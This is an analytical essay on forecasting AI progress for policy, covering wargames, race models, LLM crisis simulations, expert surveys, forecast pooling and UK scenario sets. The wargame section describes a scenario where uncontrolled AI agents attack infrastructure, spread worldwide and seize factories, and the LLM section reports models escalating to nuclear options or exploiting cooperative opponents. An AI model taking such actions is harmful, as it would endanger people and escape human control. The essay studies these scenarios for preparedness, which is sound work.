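The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like today's. An expert briefs the players and answers their questions. A huge cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss the options that their imaginary staffs have prepared and recommend a response. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack and have since spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over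 factories. The players make new recommendations, and the facilitator then asks them to judge their first recommendations in hindsight.

In most wargames, someone has to decide what the players' moves achieve, a step called adjudication. Robot Insurgency needs almost none, because its designers wrote the second turn in advance and the agents spread no matter what the players do. This keeps the runs short and comparable, but the players never find out whether their response would have worked.

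Note-takers record the questions players argue about and the capabilities and plans they ask for or turn out to need. RAND analysts then compare the notes from all the runs. In Robot Insurgency, every group debated who had launched the attack, because each answer called for a different response and the government could not pursue them all at once. If China was responsible, players saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks.

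Players also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, both ready before any attack. Backup power helps a hospital whoever the attacker is, so the exercise gives officials a reason to fund it early. Officials can't use the exercise to estimate how likely such an attack is, because the designers included one in every run.

### How beliefs about AGI changed the advice

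Predd and colleagues ran RAND's Two Moonshots exercise six times. In the exercise, US intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company asks for direct government support because its system has passed what the company claims is the threshold for AGI.

The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up US progress or counter China's, while those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China.

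These beliefs could change the technology's path as well as the policy response. Players often proposed more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. Investment and computing power are inputs to the structural models in the previous section, so a government that followed this advice because it expected AGI soon might make AGI arrive sooner.

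The exercise is weaker evidence that the definition caused the advice. Players brought their own definitions, and someone who already distrusted China may have preferred a definition that justified urgency. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that a lead in AGI would last for decades and the other half that rivals would catch up within months, keeping everything else the same.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safety constraints as open weights, which anyone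 could download and run, and the government lost the leverage it had held over FlowGPT.

Participants spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding to them. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Officials can start fixing both problems now by agreeing on a threshold for declaring a crisis and surveying hospital networks, even without knowing when AI will master month-long projects.

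### Games with rival teams

In RAND's two US exercises, China's actions come from the script, so the players can't discover how a rival would answer their moves. Intelligence Rising, a game that academics began developing in the late 2010s, instead gives the rivals their own teams, usually one each for the United States and China and two for technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, some in secret, and a facilitator resolves all the choices together, often by rolling dice.

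*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader near the end to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one team usually broke the agreement.

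The AI Futures Project has also run its own exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. The exercise begins in April 2027 of the group's AI 2027 scenario, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. One player acts as the AI. Adler describes playing this role in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*. Each 30-minute round of his game represented a few months, and he admits that a real superintelligence would plan better than he could.

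| Exercise | Runs | Who played | What recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts | Disputes over who had launched the attack |
| RAND's European exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each run | Disputes over what counts as a national crisis |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8 to 12 people, often working in AI or training to | Company races, espionage and late attacks on the leader |
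| AI Futures Project | Over 30 | 8 to 14 people, among them AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists | Cyberattacks in every run and superintelligence in most |

The last two exercises both suggest that competition tends to end in attacks, but each starts from a race. An exercise that begins just after China has stolen an AI system is also very likely to include more cyberattacks.

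### Changing one rule in a simulated race

Games with human players are slow, and designers rarely replay one with a single rule changed. A computer can do this thousands of times. In an agent-based model, many simulated actors follow simple rules, such as copying whichever competitor earns most, and the analyst observes the resulting pattern.

*To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a model of this kind for AI races, in which developers choose whether to follow safety precautions. In a simplified version with two developers, the first to finish wins a market worth 100, and if they finish together they get 50 each. Ignoring precautions makes a developer twice as fast but carries a 60% risk of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Payoffs are per unit of time, so finishing twice as fast doubles them. If both developers follow precautions, they earn 50 each. If both ignore them, they earn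 2 × 0.4 × 50, or 40 each on average. If only one ignores them, it earns 2 × 0.4 × 100, or 80 on average, and the other earns nothing.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public finds out about an unsafe developer and nobody adopts its product. If an inspector catches each fast developer half the time and bars it from the market, the result depends on who then gets its customers.

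| A developer's payoff if it is | No inspector | Inspector, barred firm's customers lost | Inspector, rival gains the customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, with a cautious rival | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fast, with a cautious rival | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Cautious, with a fast rival | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Fast, with a fast rival | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Without an inspector, speed gives each developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both choose it and end up with 40 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had been cautious. If an inspector bars a firm for moving fast and its customers are lost, each developer does best by matching its rival. If the rival gains those customers, caution gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. The inspector catches the same share of fast developers in both versions, but only the second removes the reason to race.

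In a large population where customers are lost, the outcome also depends on how many developers are cautious at the start. If a share *x* of developers is cautious, a fast developer earns 20 + 20*x* on average and a cautious one earns 50*x*, so caution earns more only when *x* is above two-thirds. Below that, developers who copy the most successful will abandon caution one after another, even with the inspector in place.

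*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives two general thresholds for the risk of disaster in a race without inspection. If ignoring precautions multiplies speed by *s*, developers as a group do better with caution when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, but they learn to be cautious only when it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 is there because fast developers win three times as much of the market as cautious ones in an evenly divided population. If ignoring precautions doubles speed, the thresholds are 50% and 83%. When the risk is between these, developers race even though they would all be better off if everyone were cautious.

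When the risk of disaster is below 50%, enforced caution makes the developers worse off. With a 20% risk, for example, two fast developers earn 80 each. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) likewise finds that punishing every unsafe developer can reduce social welfare in some short races. But a government should not treat a 49% risk of disaster as acceptable, because in *To regulate or not* the risk falls only on the developer that takes it. The payoffs leave out harm to anyone else, such as a patient in a hospital that loses power.

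The model's numbers are also assumptions, since nobody has measured how much speed an AI company gains by skipping safety checks. The model is more useful for finding rules that might backfire and details that matter, such as what happens to a barred firm's customers.

### Language models as players

Diplomats write messages, bluff and misread each other, behavior that is hard to express as payoffs. Researchers have therefore started using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to play the diplomats.

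Early simulations of national leaders produced alarming results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had five models act as leaders of rival nations while another model described the consequences of their decisions. Their options ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. All five models initially escalated by a statistically significant amount. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

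An analyst can't tell from these experiments alone whether people would have done the same. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same two-move crisis between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions. The models matched the experts on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, describes the models in that experiment as significantly more aggressive than the experts.

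Their level of aggression also depended on the instructions. The results changed when the researchers had a model write out a discussion between team members instead of only listing the team's actions. The simulated members barely engaged with one another, so the discussion lacked the arguments that RAND's note-takers are there to record.

A newer comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), found closer initial agreement between models and people. It tested six models on four real-world crises for which human results were available. The models chose roughly as people did in the first rounds but diverged later. When they explained their choices, they emphasised stability and cooperation and seldom reasoned about how to beat an opponent. The late divergence is a serious problem for projections, because analysts simulate crises mainly to learn where a series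 of moves and countermoves leads.

Models also differ from one another. *AI Arms and Influence* describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this ruined them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent. The paper's own study found very similar behavior in later versions of these models. An analyst who uses one model to play every government therefore gives them all the same tendencies.

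Running more simulations can show more precisely how a model behaves, but not whether a government would behave the same way. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, tests eight models in six roles, with at least 1,613 observations for each combination of model and role. It also compares the models' choices with records of territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015. This comparison is a better test of whether the models behave like governments, but it is imperfect because their training data probably included accounts of many of those crises.

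*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) makes a more modest claim for the method. It uses models mainly to test theories of international relations rather than to show that the models behave like human leaders. Researchers can change one feature of a conflict at a time and read each model's private reasoning, which they can rarely do with people. The written reasoning may not be what produced the choice, but comparing conditions still provides information about the models. The results would apply most directly to hospital defence if governments or attackers started letting such models make decisions.

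### What a simulated choice can prove

A single run of a game can prove that an option exists or that a plan is missing. If one group of experienced officials can't agree on what counts as a crisis, their government should check whether it has a written threshold, which it can do without running the game again.

Estimating how often an outcome would occur takes far more runs. Even if only 61% of similar groups favoured a policy, all six groups in Two Moonshots would recommend it about one time in 20. Having more players in each run adds little information, because people in the same room influence each other. Robot Insurgency's 50 players are closer to four observations than to 50, and those four differ slightly because RAND changed the scenario between runs.

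Even 43 games can only show how often something happens under the game's own rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they report that companies outpaced governments in most games. Similarly, US teams rarely took full control of AI companies, but facilitators had made them pass extra checks representing Congress and the courts. Both results may well be realistic, but they follow partly from the designers' beliefs, so they can't be independent evidence for those beliefs. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) therefore overstates the results when it claims that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

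Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. The three facilitators whose recollections they analysed had helped design the game and co-wrote the study. Facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, including all those in the five games held at effective altruism conferences. None of the in-person games took place in China, so people with little experience of Chinese government probably made many of China's decisions.

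The AI Futures Project's exercises are circular in another way. More than a dozen of them informed the AI 2027 scenario, and the exercise now starts from a point in that scenario. If players reach a similar ending, that adds little support for the scenario.

Defenders of gaming mostly answer that they are not trying to predict. Girven writes that RAND's exercises are meant to improve preparedness by finding out which decisions, capabilities and plans a crisis would require. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all in advance. *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from the AI Futures Project, compares the task to planning for a third world war and notes that the US military games a conflict over Taiwan in great detail despite the uncertainty.

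This is a good defence of using games to find gaps in plans, but a weaker one of Girven's other claim, that the runs together form a growing empirical base on how people reason about AGI. The games record how the players reasoned, but RAND has not yet shown that officials in a real crisis, with careers and lives at stake, would reason the same way. Researchers could start to test this by publishing each group's recommendations and comparing them with what governments do when a similar incident occurs.

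A more useful exercise for the hospital budget would run the same cyberattack with two sets of groups, one told that hospitals have working backup systems and the other told that they don't. The designers could then see whether officials with backups waited for better evidence before blaming another country. Engineers would still have to estimate how many hospitals the backups would keep open, because the scenario's writer would choose the number used in the game.

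## Expert forecasts and merging several sources

To settle the hospital budget, officials need a probability that AI systems will manage month-long projects by the end of 2028. Trend lines and structural models can provide one, but only if their assumptions hold. A game can't, because its designers choose what happens. Experts can allow for obstacles that the equations leave out, such as a new law or a shortage of electricity, but their answers depend heavily on the question's wording.

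### How the question changes the answer

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 in the team's summer 2022 survey of 738 researchers.

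OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which probably explains much of the 13-year shift. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers changed their forecasts for the distant goal far more than for the narrower tasks, which suggests that the distant forecast is less stable.

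Other respondents in the 2023 survey were asked about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 forecast for machines that can do every task. Such machines should also be able to do every occupation, so the two dates ought to be close. The survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, although Sarma and colleagues describe the later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Respondents to the labour question had first estimated dates for four occupations, including surgeon, and had thought of a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have brought more obstacles to mind.

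The question format also affects forecasts. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put the 50% date for machine intelligence 34 years away. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, which put the date 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves both require judgement.

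AI Impacts, the project behind these surveys, has since published a 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes it as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### A panel that answers again

In a panel survey, the same people answer questions repeatedly, so analysts can see who changes their mind and who turns out to be right. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs one on AI with specialists, economists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects the agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.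 The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a date of 2047.

Reporting that experts expect AGI in 2050 would leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 to account for this gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

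The definition is also demanding, because the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. An attacker might pay ten times as much for a system that can only break into networks. The Forecasting Research Institute's next round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, is closer to what the hospital officials need, because it asked about financial losses from cybercrime and about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

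FRI can later score forecasts of what a panel will agree on, but such questions can confuse the people answering. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal examined a question from an earlier round about whether AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. FRI first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030.

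In titotal's example, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. For the question FRI actually asked, titotal calculates that a similar expert's best answer would be about 35% if the scoring squares errors and about 20% if it doesn't. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. FRI corrected its wording but pointed out that the report's main findings also rested on other evidence. titotal suggests asking for the expert's own probability and then, separately, for a forecast of the panel's answer.

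### How to score a probability

The Brier score squares the difference between a stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.49. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead would raise it to 0.25.

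A score on a single question is weak evidence of forecasting skill, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Analysts therefore use many questions to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts were generally well calibrated, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

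### The record on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table gives the probabilities for four AI results that occurred, with Brier scores calculated as if each had been a yes-or-no question.

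| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

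Both groups would have scored better on every row if they had forecast 50%. But the same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours such rules. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

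The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) AI panel has underestimated progress on benchmarks too. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of that forecast. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The panel's forecast for time horizons also soon looked too low. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by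 the end of the year, but METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Moving every AI forecast earlier in response would be a mistake, because forecasters have also overestimated some kinds of progress. Levermore (2023) graded AI researchers' predictions from 2016 and found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than they expected, but game playing and robotics more slowly. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in that contest underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. Forecasters have most clearly underestimated progress on tests that a computer can mark, so there is more reason to move the date earlier for METR's kind of task than for running a hospital.

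AI systems now make forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026. Officials would most like to ask these systems conditional questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. However, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. FRI is preparing a new test.

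### Two ways to average probabilities

Suppose officials have three sources for their question about 2028. A trend line gives 70%, a structural model gives 30% and an expert panel gives 5%. The analyst weights them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

The simplest method is to take the weighted average of the probabilities, known as a linear pool:

0.4 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.385

The alternative is to average the log odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and their natural logarithms here are 0.85, −0.85 and −2.94. The weighted average is

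0.4 × 0.85 + 0.3 × (−0.85) + 0.3 × (−2.94) = −0.80

Converting back gives 1/(1 + e^0.80), or about 31%.

The results differ because going from 5% to 0.5% is a large change in log odds but a small one in probability, which is what a linear pool averages. If the experts had said 0.5%, the linear pool would fall only to 37%, but the log-odds average would fall to 18%. If they had said zero, the log-odds average would be zero regardless of the other sources' estimates.

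A linear pool suits rival models when the analyst thinks one of them is right but can't tell which. The weights are then the probabilities that each model is right, and the 38.5% follows from the rules of probability. Averaging log odds makes more sense when the sources are people who have studied the same question carefully and who deliberately distinguish between 5% and 0.5%. In this example, the 5% may just reflect how panellists respond to an unfamiliar question, which favours the linear pool.

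Both methods always give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, find unrelated evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Taken together, their evidence supports odds of (7/3)², or a probability of 84%, but both averages stay at 70%. A forecast more extreme than the average is justified only if the evidence is unrelated, and in AI forecasting it seldom is.

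### Why not average the dates

Analysts often summarise several forecasts by averaging their median dates. The next table extends the three imaginary sources to later years.

| Source | Weight | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2034 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 0.4 | 70% | 90% | 97% | 2027 |
| Structural model | 0.3 | 30% | 45% | 65% | 2031 |
| Expert panel | 0.3 | 5% | 8% | 17% | 2047 |
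| Linear pool | | 38.5% | 52% | 63% | 2030 |

The weighted average of the three medians is 2034, but the chance that the capability arrives by then is 97% according to the trend line and only 17% according to the experts. The average would be the same if all three sources had medians of 2034 and gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2028. A minister shown only "2034" could not tell whether the risk by 2028 was 10% or 38.5%.

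The same confusion can occur when combining ranges. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives a hypothetical example in which past cases suggest three to four years between major breakthroughs and a trend suggests one and a half to two. It says a combined model might predict two to three years, with wider error bars. But a linear pool would put no probability between two and three years, because neither source does.

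For any linear pool, the variance of the merged forecast has two parts:

Σ*wᵢσᵢ*² + Σ*wᵢ*(*μᵢ* − *μ*)²

Here *wᵢ* is each source's weight, *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are its mean and standard deviation, and *μ* is the weighted average of the means. The first sum is the sources' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts from FRI's expert panel. An analyst who takes a typical expert's range and centres it on the average date therefore leaves out about half of the variation.

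### Weighting sources by their record

The weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 were assumed. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for calculating weights from experts' performance. Each expert first answers seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

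The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those shares by at least as much as this one did. An information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score is below a chosen minimum.

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, each answer ten seed questions. Ana's ranges contain every true answer, with five in each middle band, so her calibration score is about 0.55. Ben's narrower ranges give him twice Ana's information score, but four true answers are above his highest figure and three are in each middle band, so his calibration score is about 0.008. Multiplying calibration by information gives weights in the ratio 0.55 × 1 to 0.008 × 2, so Ana gets about 97% of the total weight.

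Choosing sources by performance can matter more than having many of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a difference that was not statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. Analysts who select the best performers should still test them on new questions, because some will have done well by luck.

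The choice of seed questions can determine which forecasters get more weight. On the four AI questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) tournament, domain experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters, so using those questions as seeds would favour the experts. Using the hydrogen question would favour the superforecasters. For month-long software projects, recent AI benchmarks are probably better seeds. They may not help with longer-range questions, because FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on risks by 2100. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecast has yet resolved, so nobody can have a track record on AGI itself.

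### When every source uses the same data

Trend lines and the AI Futures Model both rely on METR's time horizons, and FRI's panellists predicted future horizons from a METR baseline. Combining these forecasts as if they were independent would count the same evidence several times.

Suppose the analyst in the worked example finds another trend line, fitted to the same horizons, that also gives 70%. Adding it with a weight of 0.4 and rescaling the weights raises the linear pool from 38.5% to 47.5%, although the new line adds no information about AI.

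Shared errors also make a group of forecasts less reliable than its size suggests. If *n* equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of *r* between each pair, averaging them is only as accurate as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Four forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasts. Even a hundred would be worth no more than 1.25.

Forecasters also influence one another. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) reports that Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Several other forecasters, including some who usually expected faster progress, said this seemed a bit high. After METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought 10% was about right again. The final number thus reflects both METR's data and other forecasters' opinions, so an analyst who averaged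 it with their forecasts would count some of those opinions twice.

Analysts can reduce double counting by listing the main inputs to each source and giving sources that share an input one combined weight. They can also change a shared input in every source at once to see how much the merged probability depends on it. For example, if METR's starting horizon for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours, the trend line and the structural model would both give later dates, and the experts might too. New kinds of evidence also help. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project has added company revenue and AI's effect on researchers' productivity to its model.

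### Doubt about the model itself

Varying a model's parameters does not account for uncertainty about its form, which can greatly change the forecast. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data uses four growth curves. Based on a rough reading of the published intervals, the chance that AI can do month-long tasks by the end of 2028 is about 80% if growth is exponential, over 95% for each of the two accelerating curves, and close to zero if ability levels off.

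The three growing curves average about 92%, so the merged probability is 92% multiplied by the chance that ability doesn't level off. Giving the levelling-off curve a weight of 10% results in 83%, a weight of 25% in 69%, and a weight of 50% in 46%. Because all four curves fit the past about equally well, the analyst has to choose the weight using other evidence, such as how long companies can keep buying more chips, or judgement.

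Even a weighted set of models leaves out models that nobody has thought of. Forecasters usually allow for these by adjusting the final result. Lifland did this with the AI Futures Model, delaying the 90th percentile far more than the median because a model might omit many possible causes of delay. Cotra adjusted in the other direction, raising the trend's projection for the end of 2026 to 24 hours. A month later, Planned Obsolescence gave a new guess of over 100 hours for the kind of task METR uses.

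Cotra's adjustment went in the right direction but was far too small, and the next forecaster could adjust in the wrong direction. Since individual forecasters in FRI's tournament failed to beat a simple trend, an analyst who departs from the trend should have a specific reason. If the analyst publishes that reason along with the forecast before and after the adjustment, others can check later whether the judgement improved the forecast.

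### One merged forecast or several

A single merged distribution is easier to use in a budget. Officials can multiply the probability of an attack by its likely cost, compare the result with other risks, and score the forecast afterwards. Merging also makes it harder for a minister to pick whichever model supports a decision already made. The evidence that pooled forecasts are more accurate than most individual ones is fairly strong, at least for questions that resolve within a few years.

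Showing the models separately lets officials see why their results differ. Nobody holds the merged estimate of 38.5% in the example, and officials who see only that number won't know how to revise it if a new test result contradicts the trend line. Sarma and colleagues consider structured disagreement more useful than consensus, because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. More data may settle a disagreement about facts, but not one about values. A related dispute is whether scenarios should carry probabilities.

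Analysts should normally publish the separate forecasts and their weights alongside the merged number, which is hard to interpret without them. Officials can then work out which weights would change their decision. Suppose that protecting the hospitals costs £30 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if the capability arrives by 2028, but would save nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of arrival by then is above 30%. If the trend line gets some of the weight and the model and the experts split the rest equally, the merged probability passes 30% when the trend line's weight is above 24% in a linear pool, or above 38% with averaged log odds. Officials who would give the trend line half the weight can therefore fund the protection under either method, but those who would give it 30% have to choose a method first.

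## Building a set of scenarios

Planners use scenarios to work through combinations of conditions that a single forecast doesn't cover. For example, even an accurate probability that AI systems will manage month-long projects by 2028 leaves out most of what a hospital would face. Attackers might have a model that anyone can download, or a few companies might closely guard the only capable models. Hospitals might have equally good AI to find their own weak points, or distrust it too much to install it.

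Planners start by choosing critical uncertainties, the unresolved factors that matter most to the outcome. In the simplest method, they pick two, assign each two extreme outcomes, and write a story for each of the four combinations. If the two factors are the pace of AI progress and public access to the best models, one story has fast progress with open access and another has fast progress with closed access. The stories are easy to remember, but two factors can't also cover adoption, safety and international politics. Each extra factor doubles the number of combinations, so planners need a way to discard most of them.

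### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science worked with more than 70 experts in 2023 on its first set of scenarios. They chose five critical uncertainties for AI in 2030: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 (2⁵) combinations.

The office reduced these with general morphological analysis. Analysts compare each outcome with every outcome of the other factors and discard any combination containing a pair that could not plausibly occur together. Checking pairs saves no work with five factors of two outcomes each, which make 40 pairs but only 32 combinations. It does save work with nine factors, also with two outcomes each, which make 144 pairs and 512 combinations.

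A single judgement about a pair can remove many futures. If the analysts decide that weak AI could never spread throughout the economy, they discard the eight of the 32 combinations that have low capability and high adoption. If they also decide that open access rules out high safety, they discard another six, leaving 18. The office's full check left 13.

Experts then voted for the five of the 13 scenarios they considered most diverse and informative. Voting on scenarios separately does not guarantee a varied set, because two popular ones may be very similar. This may have happened in 2023. The office later merged two of the five, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI on a Knife Edge", because both were about AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

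Checking pairs also ignores the order of events. In its notes on how the factors interact, the office expects weak international cooperation to make AI less secure, but adds that poor security could push countries to cooperate. Whether a scenario can combine poor security with close cooperation therefore depends on how long governments have had to respond.

### The 2026 edition

For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science treated job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties, bringing the number of critical uncertainties to six. It scored each from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625 possible combinations. The office kept the main themes of its earlier scenarios, rewrote them with new evidence and added one new scenario.

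| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
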